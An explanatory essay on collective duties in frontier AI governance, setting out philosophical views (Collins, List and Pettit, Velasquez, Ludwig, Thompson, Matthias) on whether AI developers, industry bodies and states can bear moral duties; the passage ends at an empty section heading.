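# Collective duty-bearers and collective obligations in frontier AI governance

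## What it means to say that a group has a duty

Moral philosophers usually begin with the duties of single people: to keep a promise, to repay a loan, to drive with care. A collective duty, if there are any, belongs to a group. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have duties of their own, or whether all such talk comes down to the duties of the people in them. The disagreement matters for the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), because many of the demands that people make there go to groups. Three typical ones:

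- "This company must make sure that its model does not help anyone build a weapon."
- "The AI industry must not let competition get ahead of safety."
- "The international community must keep advanced AI under control."

The sentences have the same grammar, but their subjects are very different things. A company has a board, managers and rules for reaching decisions, and it assigns people roles in carrying them out. No single engineer or director can guarantee how the company's model will behave after its public release. If anyone has the duty to keep the model from helping people build weapons, the natural candidate is the company itself. The next question is what the company's duty implies for the director, the safety researcher and the salesperson.

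The AI industry has no board. A trade association can speak for its members, but it is not the industry. The firms compete, and each may care most about its own success. So a demand on "the industry" is either shorthand for a demand on every firm, or a claim that the firms together owe something that none of them owes alone.

The international community adds a further complication because its members are themselves groups. In *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Stephanie Collins (2019) discusses a 2012 speech in which Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, said that the international community had a duty to find peace for Syria. She takes him to mean the states and not the UN, which has no authority to make its members bring peace. Each state can decide and act, but the states together have no common way of deciding. A duty of the international community would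 have to pass first to the states and then to their officials and citizens. Collins calls organised groups "collectives", loose alliances around a shared goal "coalitions", and all other sets of agents "combinations".

Even if a group can bear duties, showing that it has a particular duty requires a separate moral argument about the subject of that duty, such as weapons or refugees.

### Duty, blame and cause

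"The company is responsible for the outage" can mean that the company caused it, deserves blame for it, or must now repair it. Collins distinguishes these three meanings. Anything that influenced an outcome, even a storm, can be causally responsible for it. An agent deserves blame for what it has already done, and reactions such as resentment or indignation are then fitting. A duty concerns what an agent must do from now on. In Collins's account, it is a requirement that the agent should presume to be decisive, although a weightier duty can override it, and even then the agent has reason for regret. The duty-bearer is the person or group that must do what the duty requires and wrongs someone by failing to do it.

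An agent can break a duty without deserving blame. Collins imagines someone who pours poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing it is gin. The pourer is about to violate a duty not to poison the friend, and a bystander who knows the facts may knock the poison out of her hands. If nobody stops her, she owes an apology or some recompense but does not deserve blame. This example depends on Collins's choice to judge duties by the facts. A philosopher who judges them by the agent's evidence would deny that the pourer broke a duty. A developer that carefully tests a model, releases it and later learns that it helped an attacker may be in a similar position. Whether the developer failed in a duty depends partly on which standard applies.

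Members of a group may also have different shares of the duty than of the blame. Collins suggests that a member's share of the blame plausibly depends on their contribution to the wrong, while their share of the duty might depend on their power within the group. On that view, the junior programmer who wrote a faulty filter may bear more of the blame for one failure, while the chief executive, who can pay for a second team to check all filters, may bear more of the duty to prevent the next.

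### Who can claim what

Some duties are owed to a particular person, and philosophers call these directed duties. A borrower, for example, owes money to the lender, and the lender, not the neighbours, can demand it.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses a case to show how such a duty can arise without fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case for another purpose. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over and kills a child through bad luck. He is not to blame for the death, but he caused it and, like everyone who drives, had an obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener argues that the child's parents may therefore demand an answer from him about what happened, what precautions he took and whether he recognises his part in it, and that he owes this answer to them in particular. Kiener grants that the argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker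 denies that the driver is answerable, because he thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgement.

Two kinds of claimant often come up with AI. A user chooses to use a system. A third party is affected by a system it did not make, supply or choose to use. If a shop lets an AI system manage its orders and the system corrupts a wholesaler's records, the shop is a user and the wholesaler, which had no choice about the product, is a third party.

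Sometimes it is clear who is owed a duty but not who bears it. Suppose that fraudsters combine the products of several AI companies to empty the savings of thousands of people. One may think that the victims have a claim to redress before anyone has settled who must provide it, which would make the duty to provide it an unassigned duty. Whether this idea is coherent is disputed, since a claim against nobody in particular may not be a claim.

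### The puzzle

Most moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do what he or she is unable to do. Collins reasons in this way about an editorial which held that Britain must give safe harbour to more refugees. Not even the Prime Minister, acting alone, can ensure that Britain does so, and therefore the duty cannot be any one Briton's. Applied to AI, the reasoning runs:

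1. People have a claim to some outcome, for instance that no widely available AI system gives working instructions for a biological weapon.
2. No single agent can bring that outcome about. A company that holds back its own model does not hold back its competitors' models, and a state controls only the developers within its reach.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what he or she cannot do.
4. So no single agent has a duty to bring the outcome about.

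One of the three remaining possibilities is that a group has the duty. If every developer and every state did its part, the outcome would follow, so in one sense they can produce it together. But there may still be no agent able to decide on the outcome and pursue it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether being able to produce an outcome in this looser sense is enough for a duty.

Perhaps nobody has the duty. In that case, either people have no claim to the outcome, or they have a claim that no one is obliged to meet, which is hard to accept when the outcome is protection from mass death.

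The last possibility is that each agent has a smaller duty. Collins notes that an agent with only a slight influence on an outcome can be said to have a duty to make it more likely, or to try. Such a duty stays within what each agent can do, but it leaves open how much each must do, which may depend on what the others are doing. The weapon instructions might also get out even if every agent does its duty.

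### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Two well-known problems are related to this puzzle, and both began as problems about blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the first, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he extended the problem to large organisations generally, with oil spills, bank failures and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples. Punishing only individuals can mean punishing people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did.

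Thompson thinks that individual responsibility can be traced much further than people usually try to trace it. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was among its causes and did not stem from ignorance or compulsion. Officials often use an excuse that is also familiar in AI: "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, so that nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Even so, he concedes that the faults of all the individuals involved in an oil spill add up to less than the damage.

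*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A product's instructions, written or understood, mark where the maker's control ends and the user's begins. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that she misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not predict what the lift would do after it had changed its own settings, and the building's operator did not tell it to do that. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

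Either problem can occur without the other. The problem of many hands can arise without a learning machine, as when a ministry loses a thousand paper files. Matthias's gap may arise when an inventor builds a learning machine and runs it alone. The difficulty with many hands is dividing responsibility among people who may well have had enough control between them, whereas in Matthias's cases no one had enough control.

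Writers on AI often treat Matthias's responsibility gap and Thompson's problem of many hands as the same problem. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, explains Matthias's gap by the spread of agency over design, data, training, testing and use, which is closer to Thompson's problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, merges the two deliberately. He argues that the gap is only another case of many hands if AI systems are not responsible agents, and becomes a question about responsible collectives if they are. The lone inventor is hard to fit into this reduction, although one could answer that she too relies on data that other people produced. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle view that fits frontier AI better. They hold that bureaucracies and corporations left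 gaps in blame before machines could learn, and that AI creates new ones by adding more participants, less predictable behaviour and reasoning that even the designers may be unable to inspect.

Matthias's responsibility gap looks widest when one asks who controlled the machine's particular act. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Thompson similarly holds that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the specific mistake, if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. So a developer that knows its systems sometimes exceed their instructions cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not foresee a particular instance. Kiener goes further, holding that AI brings an abundance of responsible people, including engineers, testers, compliance officers and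 users. He means that they must answer for the harm, not that they deserve blame, so his claim conflicts with Matthias's less than it seems to.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes two forms of the many-hands problem. In the backward-looking form, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who was responsible. In the forward-looking form, which raises the puzzle about duties, people need to act together to achieve something. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise describe an "active responsibility" gap, in which those who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. Being unable to assign blame for a past accident does not excuse anyone from preventing future ones.

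### Who acts in frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists the others they depend on: suppliers of data and computing power, hosting services, firms that adapt a model by further training, and firms that build applications on it. When a company built a system for one task, such as screening job applicants, the developer and customer often worked together and both knew how it would be used. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and once another firm has retrained the model or built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate whose work produced which behaviour. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that this relieves developers of responsibility,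 because developers are few, they still control the core components, and the firms downstream depend on them.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026) describes AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with limited human supervision, as working within nested instructions. The developer sets standing instructions, the user adds a request within them, and a hostile outsider may insert more. Such agents can also hire people through online labour platforms, and the hired person may not know what the task is for.

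Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or investigate incidents. Some are non-profits, such as METR in the United States, and some are government institutes. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers with precise duties. He warns that independence and knowledge conflict, because detailed knowledge of an organisation tends to come from people inside it. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its models has the same difficulty. Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, give companies a place to agree on common practices. States make and enforce the rules, and they also buy and use AI.

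Many of these actors are groups, and some are groups of groups. Philosophers have taken four main positions on which of them can bear duties:

- Organised groups, such as companies and states, can bear duties in their own right, while unorganised ones cannot.
- Only individual people can bear duties, and a sentence about a company's duty is at best shorthand for what particular people must do.
- For Immanuel Kant, a state is a moral person, a single bearer of rights and of external duties, which law can impose whatever the bearer's motives.
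- Even unorganised groups can have obligations, so that several agents may together owe what none of them could achieve alone.

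## The view that organised groups bear duties in their own right

When a board votes to release an AI model, most people would say the company released it. Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that statements like this can be literally true. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. A company would pass the test if it could act for reasons of its own.

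French located those reasons in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision by these people counts as the company's. Suppose an engineer who is angry with his manager posts a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) online. Only the engineer has acted. If the directors vote at a proper meeting to publish the same weights, in line with a policy of open release, then the company has published them, and the policy is its reason. Directors may have voted for private reasons, such as the value of their share options, but that does not change what the company did or why.

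Early critics of French pointed out that organisation charts are often a poor guide to how companies decide. A sceptic can also accept the chart but argue that "the company decided" is shorthand for what most of the directors decided. The best-known reply to the second objection is Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which builds on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

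### A board that disagrees with its members

A hypothetical release board has three members. They all accept the company's rule that a model ships if and only if its tests and safeguards are both adequate. They judge the latest model as follows.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
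| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views in the bottom row are not. A board that settled every question by majority would hold that the tests were adequate, the safeguards are adequate and nothing more is needed for release, but that the model must not ship. It could not explain that to a regulator. If the board votes only on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it releases the model, although two of its three members think it should not. If it votes only on release, it holds the model back, although neither possible reason for doing so has majority support.

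When the board votes on the conditions for release, its conclusion cannot be worked out from the members' views on release alone. Suppose that C comes to agree with B on both conditions. The members are still split on release, one for and two against, but a majority now finds the safeguards inadequate, so the board holds the model back. This counts against the claim, which a sceptic may make, that the board's judgement is just the members' judgement reached indirectly.

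A third condition widens the gap. Suppose the weights must also be secure against theft, and A doubts only the security, B only the safeguards and C only the tests. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board releases a model that none of its members would have released.

List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that formal results show the problem is general. A group that must answer connected questions consistently generally cannot let its answer to each question depend only on the members' answers to that question. The group's judgements still depend on its members, but on all their opinions taken together. If no member changes any opinion and the procedure stays the same, the board's conclusion stays the same too.

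This result shows only that a board's judgement can differ from those of its members, and a spreadsheet that counted the votes would produce the same odd verdict. Unlike a spreadsheet, a board can respond once somebody notices the mismatch. It can order more tests, reconsider one of the conditions, or change the rule, and it can hold itself to that choice at the next release.

List has a separate argument that some groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit in light of their beliefs about the market, and scholars of international relations treat states similarly. List argues that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour require attributing beliefs and aims to it, that is a provisional reason to think the group really has them. People walking down a street do not meet this condition, because treating them as a single agent does not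 help explain what they do. Neither do workers on strike, who act together but still as individuals. The argument depends on the quality of the explanations, and a critic could hold that the profit-seeking firm is a convenient simplification and that a closer study of its managers would explain more.

### From agent to duty-bearer

A dog pursues aims and has no duties. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no person is responsible, but as List points out, that does not make the hurricane responsible. The wish to find someone to hold responsible is therefore no reason to appoint a company to the role. The company must have the right capacities, and List states three, which he adapts from his book with Pettit:

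- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It can choose between the options.

List and Pettit wrote these as conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which covers blame as well as duty. Since an agent can break a duty without deserving blame, as in Collins's example of the poisoned drink, the knowledge condition may be stricter than a test for duties needs. The moral agency condition is harder to drop, because a group that could not take a duty into account could not be guided by it.

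According to List, well-organised companies can meet the three conditions. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge a company's conduct with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. Pettit calls such a group "conversable". List answers the objection that only the people in a company understand moral reasons by arguing that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to them, however it does so. He would have regulators license a powerful organisation only if it can show that it meets the conditions, and perhaps only if it also has the money or insurance to pay for the harm it does.

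Collins sets a looser test. In *Group Duties*, a collective consists of agents united under a group-level decision procedure which they operate rationally and which can take moral considerations into account. Neither demand is high. A person with some inconsistent beliefs still counts as rational, and so does a group. For the procedure to be properly the group's, three things must hold:

- The members commit themselves, perhaps tacitly, to abide by its results. Motorists who occasionally speed can still have this commitment to the law.
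- The procedure draws on what the members say, vote for or go along with, but it works differently from the way any of them decides alone.
- The group needs its members' actions to carry out its decisions, and those actions belong to the group as well as to the members. Collins gives the example of a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it because the state's curriculum requires it.

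Three friends choosing where to have lunch can pass this test. They talk until all agree, and if each is too eager to please the others, they may choose pizza that none of them wanted. Collins also counts informal habits, or what people call an organisation's culture, as part of its procedure. This helps answer the complaint that French relied too much on organisation charts.

Collins's test also admits groups that List and Pettit leave out, particularly those in which one person's views determine the group's. According to Gendreau's (2020) review of her book, Collins requires that at least one member be able to use their role to attend to moral considerations, that the leader decide as leader and not for private advantage, and that members be able to leave. The difference matters for a technology company whose founder holds most of the votes. List and Pettit's view leaves room to doubt whether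 such a company has any judgement apart from the founder's. On Collins's view, the company can bear duties, provided the founder considers what the company should do when deciding for it.

Gendreau worries about commitment. She imagines a leader who sincerely governs for the group but makes decisions by rolling dice. A member who would leave if she knew about the dice has not clearly committed herself to anything, and her duties as a member look doubtful. Similarly, a researcher might join an AI developer because she believes that a safety committee decides on releases, when in fact the chief executive decides on a hunch. The company may still be a collective, but it is unclear how much she owes it.

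### Why coalitions and combinations fall short

Collins argues that groups without a decision-making procedure have no duties of their own, because duties exist to guide decisions and a group that makes no decisions cannot take a duty into account. When people say that such a group has a duty, she proposes to interpret them as saying that each member has a coordination duty, which is a duty to respond to the others with the outcome in view.

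The members of a coalition openly share a goal and are disposed to work together for it when they meet. Environmentalists are a coalition, and so are sunbathers who come to the beach separately and all lay their towels a polite distance apart. The goal must be the same for every member. Two tennis players who each say "I want to win" have different goals. Collins therefore classes bankers as a combination rather than a coalition, since each may care only about the survival of his own bank. Humanity and the people in a particular pub are also combinations.

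Whether the frontier developers are a coalition depends on the goal. If each wants to be the first to build some powerful system, they are in the same position as the tennis players. But they could all share the goal that no AI system causes a catastrophe. If they held that goal openly and were disposed to help one another achieve it, they would be a coalition around it while remaining rivals in everything else. The industry would still have no duty of its own until the developers set up a way of deciding together. Collins mentions protest movements as groups that change in this way. They may begin as a scattering of people, become a coalition and then an organisation, and fall apart once they have won, often without any clear moment of change.

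### What the members owe

If a company has a duty, its members have what Collins calls membership duties, which are duties to act within and because of their roles so that the company does what it must. These are not smaller versions of the company's duty. How much they require depends on the member's role, and plausibly also on how free the member was to refuse it.

If a developer has a duty to keep its model from helping anyone build a weapon, a director can put the matter on the agenda and vote to fund the work. A safety researcher can run the tests properly and report unwelcome results to those who decide on the release. A salesperson may have to do little more than refuse to sell a version with the safeguards removed and report what a suspicious customer asked for. None of them has to guarantee that the model is safe.

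A membership duty also covers only what a member does in her role. If the researcher breaks into the company's servers to delete a dangerous model, she is not carrying out the company's decision or using any power that the company gave her. She may be right to do it, but any duty to do it would be hers as a person and would not follow from the company's duty.

Collins (2017), in *Duties of group agents and group members*, asks whether a group's failure to do its duty implies that at least one member failed too. The release board shows why this is hard to answer. In the version with three conditions, each member judged honestly, each opposed the release, and the board followed its rule. If the model then causes the harm they feared, the company seems to have failed, but it is hard to name a member who did. One could say that the members should have stopped when they saw where their votes were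 leading, or that the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule. List holds that people can share responsibility for a group's action by knowingly carrying it out, by authorising it or by designing the organisation, so a founder who left years ago may bear some of it. He sees no guarantee that the members' shares will add up to the responsibility one would assign to a single person who did the same thing.

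### The same duties as a person?

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue against the view that companies have duties, but fewer than people do. On that view, a person has to help a stranger in danger, but perhaps a company only has to follow the law and do what its founders set it up to do. They consider six kinds of obligation: to avoid causing harm, to help those in need, to keep promises, to put past wrongs right, to give up the benefits of injustice, and to favour those to whom one is close. For each, they ask what an agent must be like to have the obligation, and whether anything about being a group prevents an agent from having it.

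It is easy to explain how harm and need can give a group duties, since a group can injure people and can often help them more effectively than a person can. Promises take more explaining. On their account, a group makes a promise when its procedure commits it to something and assigns someone to announce the commitment, and that person announces it within the limits of the role and partly because the group decided it. So if a developer's board resolves to have outsiders test every new model, and its spokesperson announces the resolution, the company has promised. If the spokesperson invents the commitment, the company is not bound in this way.

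Promises and the duty to repair past wrongs also require that the agent who owes is the one who promised or did wrong. This is a problem for companies because they merge and split, which people normally do not. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that groups can have the same kinds of continuity as people. A group's later decisions grow out of its earlier ones, and its members come and go gradually, so it can replace everyone over time and remain the same group. Mergers and splits, such as the division of Germany after 1945, are hard cases, but they would be hard for people too if people divided. The argument shows that a new name and a new board are not enough to cancel a developer's safety promise, though it does not settle what happens to the promise when another company absorbs the developer.

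The obligation to give up the benefits of injustice does not seem to apply to businesses. If vandals wreck a coffee shop and its customers go to another shop down the road, the second shop apparently owes the first nothing. Collins and Lawford-Smith replace the shops with two people selling flowers on the street, one of whom has lost her stock to thieves, and get the same answer. They conclude that competition explains the result, whoever is competing. They admit that a few pairs of cases cannot prove the general claim.

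Collins and Lawford-Smith also consider whether a group's duties are weaker than a person's because the group exists for a particular purpose. An oil company exists to find oil, so it might seem too much to ask it to stop. They point out that people too have projects that shape their lives, and that morality is usually thought to leave some room for these. Companies can also change their purpose. The same reasoning applies to a developer that says it cannot hold back a model because it exists to build such models. A person whose career depended on a dangerous project could say much the same, and that would not settle whether they should continue. Being a company therefore does not weaken the developer's duties, though this comparison does not establish how much it must give up.

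Another objection is that members would be burdened twice, once by their own duties and again by the group's. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that neither kind of duty always takes priority. An employee may have to miss a lunch she promised to a friend because her company must deal with an emergency, but on another day the friend's need may be more serious.

### A developer, an industry body and a state

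A frontier developer, with its board, rules and assigned roles, passes all these tests fairly easily. Industry standards are also relevant to whether it can respond to moral reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria require a firm to provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its frontier models throughout their life, and that these assessments may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment. A company with a working process of this kind can judge a release to be wrong and act on that judgement. A process that exists only on paper would be weaker evidence of this capacity, but a company that ignores its safety process is still able to follow it, and so can still be failing in a duty.

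Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a non-profit organisation led by an executive director, with an operating board of representatives from its member companies, which fund it through fees. It identifies good practices, supports research and helps its members, governments and others share information about the safety and security of frontier AI. The Forum does not claim there any power to order a member to hold back a model. All its members have signed an agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* presents the sharing between firms as voluntary.

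The Forum has people who decide for it and staff who act for it, so on Collins's test it is a collective and can have duties. For instance, it can have a duty to the public to apply its membership criteria honestly, or a duty to members to handle their warnings with care. It cannot have a duty to ensure that its members release only safe models, because, like the UN in the case of Syria, it has no means of making them comply. The Forum also does not turn "the AI industry" into a duty-bearer, since its members have not handed over their decisions about releases.

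Collins would also count looser arrangements. She thinks that states working together on an invasion, or companies that fix prices, can form a collective. By that standard, a few developers that agreed on a common rule for pausing, and on a way of deciding when it applied, might become a duty-bearer without founding an organisation. Erskine (2024) would probably disagree. In *AI and the future of IR*, she denies that "coalitions of the willing", the G7 and the G20 are moral agents, because they lack a formal structure for deliberating and acting as one body. She requires more than Collins does. An institution needs an identity beyond that of its members, a way of reaching and reviewing decisions that may differ from theirs, the means to carry those decisions out, an identity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Whether a pact between developers meets these requirements may depend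 on its surviving their first disagreement.

Most states meet both tests. Britain makes decisions through its parliament, ministries and courts, and it gives people roles in carrying out those decisions. Even paying tax at a certain rate is such a role. Erskine excludes failed states, which can no longer decide or act as a single body. Collins adds that a state's members can themselves be collectives, such as the House of Commons. A government institute that tests AI models is plausibly another. It would then have its own duties and a membership duty to use its position to get the state to meet its duties, for example by telling ministers that a model failed its tests.

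### Can a company control itself?

Control is the condition that a company seems least certain to meet. Suppose a board decides to delay a model for six months. The investors object and replace the directors within the week, and the model ships on schedule. It may seem that the company never had the power to delay the model, and that any duty to delay it would have been impossible to fulfil.

The answer depends on who overruled the board, and how. If the investors used voting rights that the company's constitution gives them, then the company's own procedure produced both the delay and its reversal. Collins and Lawford-Smith compare a group that replaces an earlier decision in this way to a person who changes her mind. The board may have lacked control, but it is only part of the company, so it would be a mistake to look only at the directors when asking what the company can do. If the company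 had a duty to delay, it breached that duty, and the investors helped it do so.

Outside pressure is different, such as when a government threatens to seize the company unless it releases the model. Erskine distinguishes an agent's capacity to reflect and choose from its freedom to act on a given occasion. A soldier whose commander holds a gun to her head is still a moral agent, though one might excuse what she does. Likewise, a company under such a threat remains a duty-bearer but may have an excuse in that case. But if a parent company makes all the important decisions, the duty more plausibly belongs to the larger group.

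Not every company qualifies as a duty-bearer on this view. Collins requires a collective's decisions to fit reasonably well with its earlier ones unless something has changed, and a firm whose factions kept reversing each other's decisions would not meet that requirement. Stability is a matter of degree, and outsiders can judge it better from a company's record than from its constitution.

### Companies and machines

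If an organisation can have duties without a mind of its own in the ordinary sense, perhaps an AI system can too. List argues that an agent needs states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and an ability to act on them. These can exist in a brain, a computer or the arrangements between people, so he suggests that companies are in effect artificial intelligences built out of people. On this view, a machine could in principle meet the conditions of moral agency, knowledge and control, though List does not claim that any existing system does. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or legal representatives who take on full responsibility, are fit to answer for what the systems do.

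Erskine agrees that institutions show that moral agency does not require a human body or feelings, but she holds that present AI systems are tools of the people and institutions that use them. They lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to examine the aims and rules that others gave them and to change them for reasons of their own. Engineers call the Phalanx, a naval weapon, autonomous because it can find, track and fire at a target without a human command. But it cannot assess whether it should fire, whereas a company can rewrite its release policy because it has come to think the old one wrong.

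Erskine's requirement poses a problem for List's proposals for building moral machines, which are to program moral limits into a system or to train it on examples of good decisions. Erskine would object that a machine that can only follow its makers' rules is not choosing, and that a machine that could choose might choose badly. List could reply that people also get their values from others. They would then disagree about how far an agent must be able to revise the values it was given, and Erskine does not say exactly how far. She made her judgement in 2024 and says that it needs reassessing as the technology develops. The ability to write and alter software is not enough to meet her standard, since a system might use it only to pursue aims that it cannot question.

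She is more immediately concerned about people who treat a machine as a moral agent before it is one. She describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that selects its own targets but needs a human operator to enter a password and authorise the shot. Research on automation shows that people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and an operator who does that may come to feel that the machine decided. Erskine sees no reason to think institutions are immune. If a release board approves a model because an AI system assessed it as safe, the board may feel that it shared the decision with the system. On her view it did not, and the company still bears the whole duty.

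## The view that only individual people bear duties

Individualists hold that only people can have moral duties. They can accept the sentence "the company must test its models", but they deny that the company is a duty-bearer in addition to its directors, managers and staff. The philosopher Jan Narveson argues that individuals are all there is, so nothing else can literally bear responsibility. He allows that people often act because they belong to a group, and that claims about groups therefore need analysis. But he thinks credit and blame should depend on each person's contribution to what the group did.

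### Where actions begin

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez gave the best-known version of the argument in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). He says that an act originates in whoever formed the plan for it, perhaps with help, and carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. If a board votes to publish a model's weights and an engineer uploads them, the directors formed the plan and the engineer pressed the keys. The company has no mind to form a plan and no body to move, so the act cannot have originated in it.

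This example also shows a difficulty, because in a large organisation one person often makes the plan and another makes the movements that carry it out. Velasquez can answer that an act may originate in several people at once. But his definition covers only deliberate acts, so carelessness, which is a more likely fault in an AI accident, needs a separate account.

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) claims that a central argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. A company can train a model that none of its employees could have trained alone. But the employees may have trained it together, so it does not follow that something other than the employees trained it.

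He also denies that companies really intend anything. As Fourie (2026) summarises the argument in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, a person's intentions exist in a conscious mind, while a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Either people find it useful to describe the company as if it had a mind, or an authority such as a court declares that everyone must treat it that way. David Rönnegard similarly accepts that companies are legal agents but thinks that talk of their moral responsibilities is at best a metaphor.

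List treats the success of such descriptions as evidence that companies really have aims. He and Velasquez could agree on every fact about how a company works and still disagree about whether only a conscious mind can have aims.

### What sentences about groups mean

Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, explains how sentences about groups can be true even if there are no group agents. "We lifted a bench" can mean that each of us lifted a bench, or that we lifted one together. If we lifted it together, each of us, and nobody else, helped raise it. The lifting was one event with several agents, and Ludwig sees no need to count the group as another agent.

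He treats institutions the same way. When the US Supreme Court makes a ruling, each justice contributes by voting as a justice. On this analysis, "the board released the model" means that the directors contributed, as directors, to its release. For a group to intend something, each member must intend to help bring about a plan under which everyone does their part, so two people who each plan to trick the other into lifting the bench do not share an intention.

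Ludwig concludes that any claim about a group's moral responsibility must reduce entirely to claims about its members' responsibilities. Otherwise, he argues, blaming a company would put no pressure on anyone to change what it does. This shows that responsibility has to reach the members somehow, but it does not clearly show that the company bears none itself, because Collins's membership duties also connect what a company owes to what its members must do.

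Ludwig denies that dividing a company's responsibility among a thousand employees would leave each with almost none. He imagines ten men who beat someone to death, each landing an equal share of the blows, all of which were necessary. If blame followed causal contribution, each man would bear only a tenth of it, and the gang could reduce everyone's blame by recruiting more members. Ludwig holds instead that each man is as responsible as if he had acted alone, and he extends this to harms that a group foresees but does not intend. Narveson, by contrast, assigns proportional shares. Individualists therefore disagree about how much responsibility each person bears, though they agree that only individuals bear it. Ludwig's chapter is about blame for past harm and sets aside roles and hierarchies, so it does not settle how a junior engineer's share compares with a director's.

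### Three separate claims

People who reject group duties often run three claims together:

- Groups are not agents at all.
- Groups can act, but they lack the capacities that moral agency requires.
- Assigning duties to groups lets individuals escape their own.

Velasquez, Narveson and Ludwig argue that groups are not agents. If they are right, companies have no duties. But someone who thinks groups are agents may still reject corporate duties. Hedahl (2013), in *The collective fallacy*, argues that people can act intentionally as a group without the group itself being a moral agent. Pekka Mäkelä doubts that groups are autonomous, because a group gets its aims from the people who set it up and run it, much as a robot gets its aims from its makers.

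Whether a group counts as a moral agent depends on the standard used. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), groups without an inner life cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense but may be in a weaker one. Adults tell a two-year-old that it ought not to hurt people, without thinking that the child deserves to suffer if it does. Similarly, one can say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poor countries without supposing that it could deserve to suffer. This is a reason to distinguish duty from blame, since a company may be unfit for some kinds of blame and still be able to do what a duty requires.

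Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, describes the missing capacity as moral care, the weight an agent gives to other people's interests when deciding what to do. People can lack care without being aware of it. A healthy bus passenger may keep her seat because she has not noticed the frail man standing next to her, and she may not have noticed because she cared too little to look. Miller compares groups to children because neither can exercise adequate care alone. In Miller's view, people with enough knowledge and authority therefore have to make sure that a group's rules take others' interests into account. A company also feels pressure to reform only if somebody in it does and calls a vote.

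A defender of corporate duties can reply that a company's procedures may give weight to other people's interests regardless of what anyone feels. But Piovarchy points out that some group agents seem unable to respond to certain kinds of considerations. If so, whether a particular AI developer can take the public's interests into account depends partly on how it is organised.

The claim about escape, by contrast, could be true even if companies were full moral agents. Miller fears that if "the company" has to make amends, each person in it will wait for someone else to begin. And if the company's blame passes down to all its members, it falls on some who did nothing wrong. Velasquez likewise objects that punishing a company always punishes its members, who may be innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* calls critics who raise this sort of objection normative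 individualists and distinguishes them from methodological individualists, who doubt that groups are moral agents.

Fairness is a good reason to find out what each person did. It does not show that the company had no duty, since a company and its directors can both fail. It also does not rule out making companies pay. Miller supports holding companies legally liable and points out that an insurer routinely pays for collisions for which none of the insurer's employees could be morally responsible.

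### Duties inside a frontier developer

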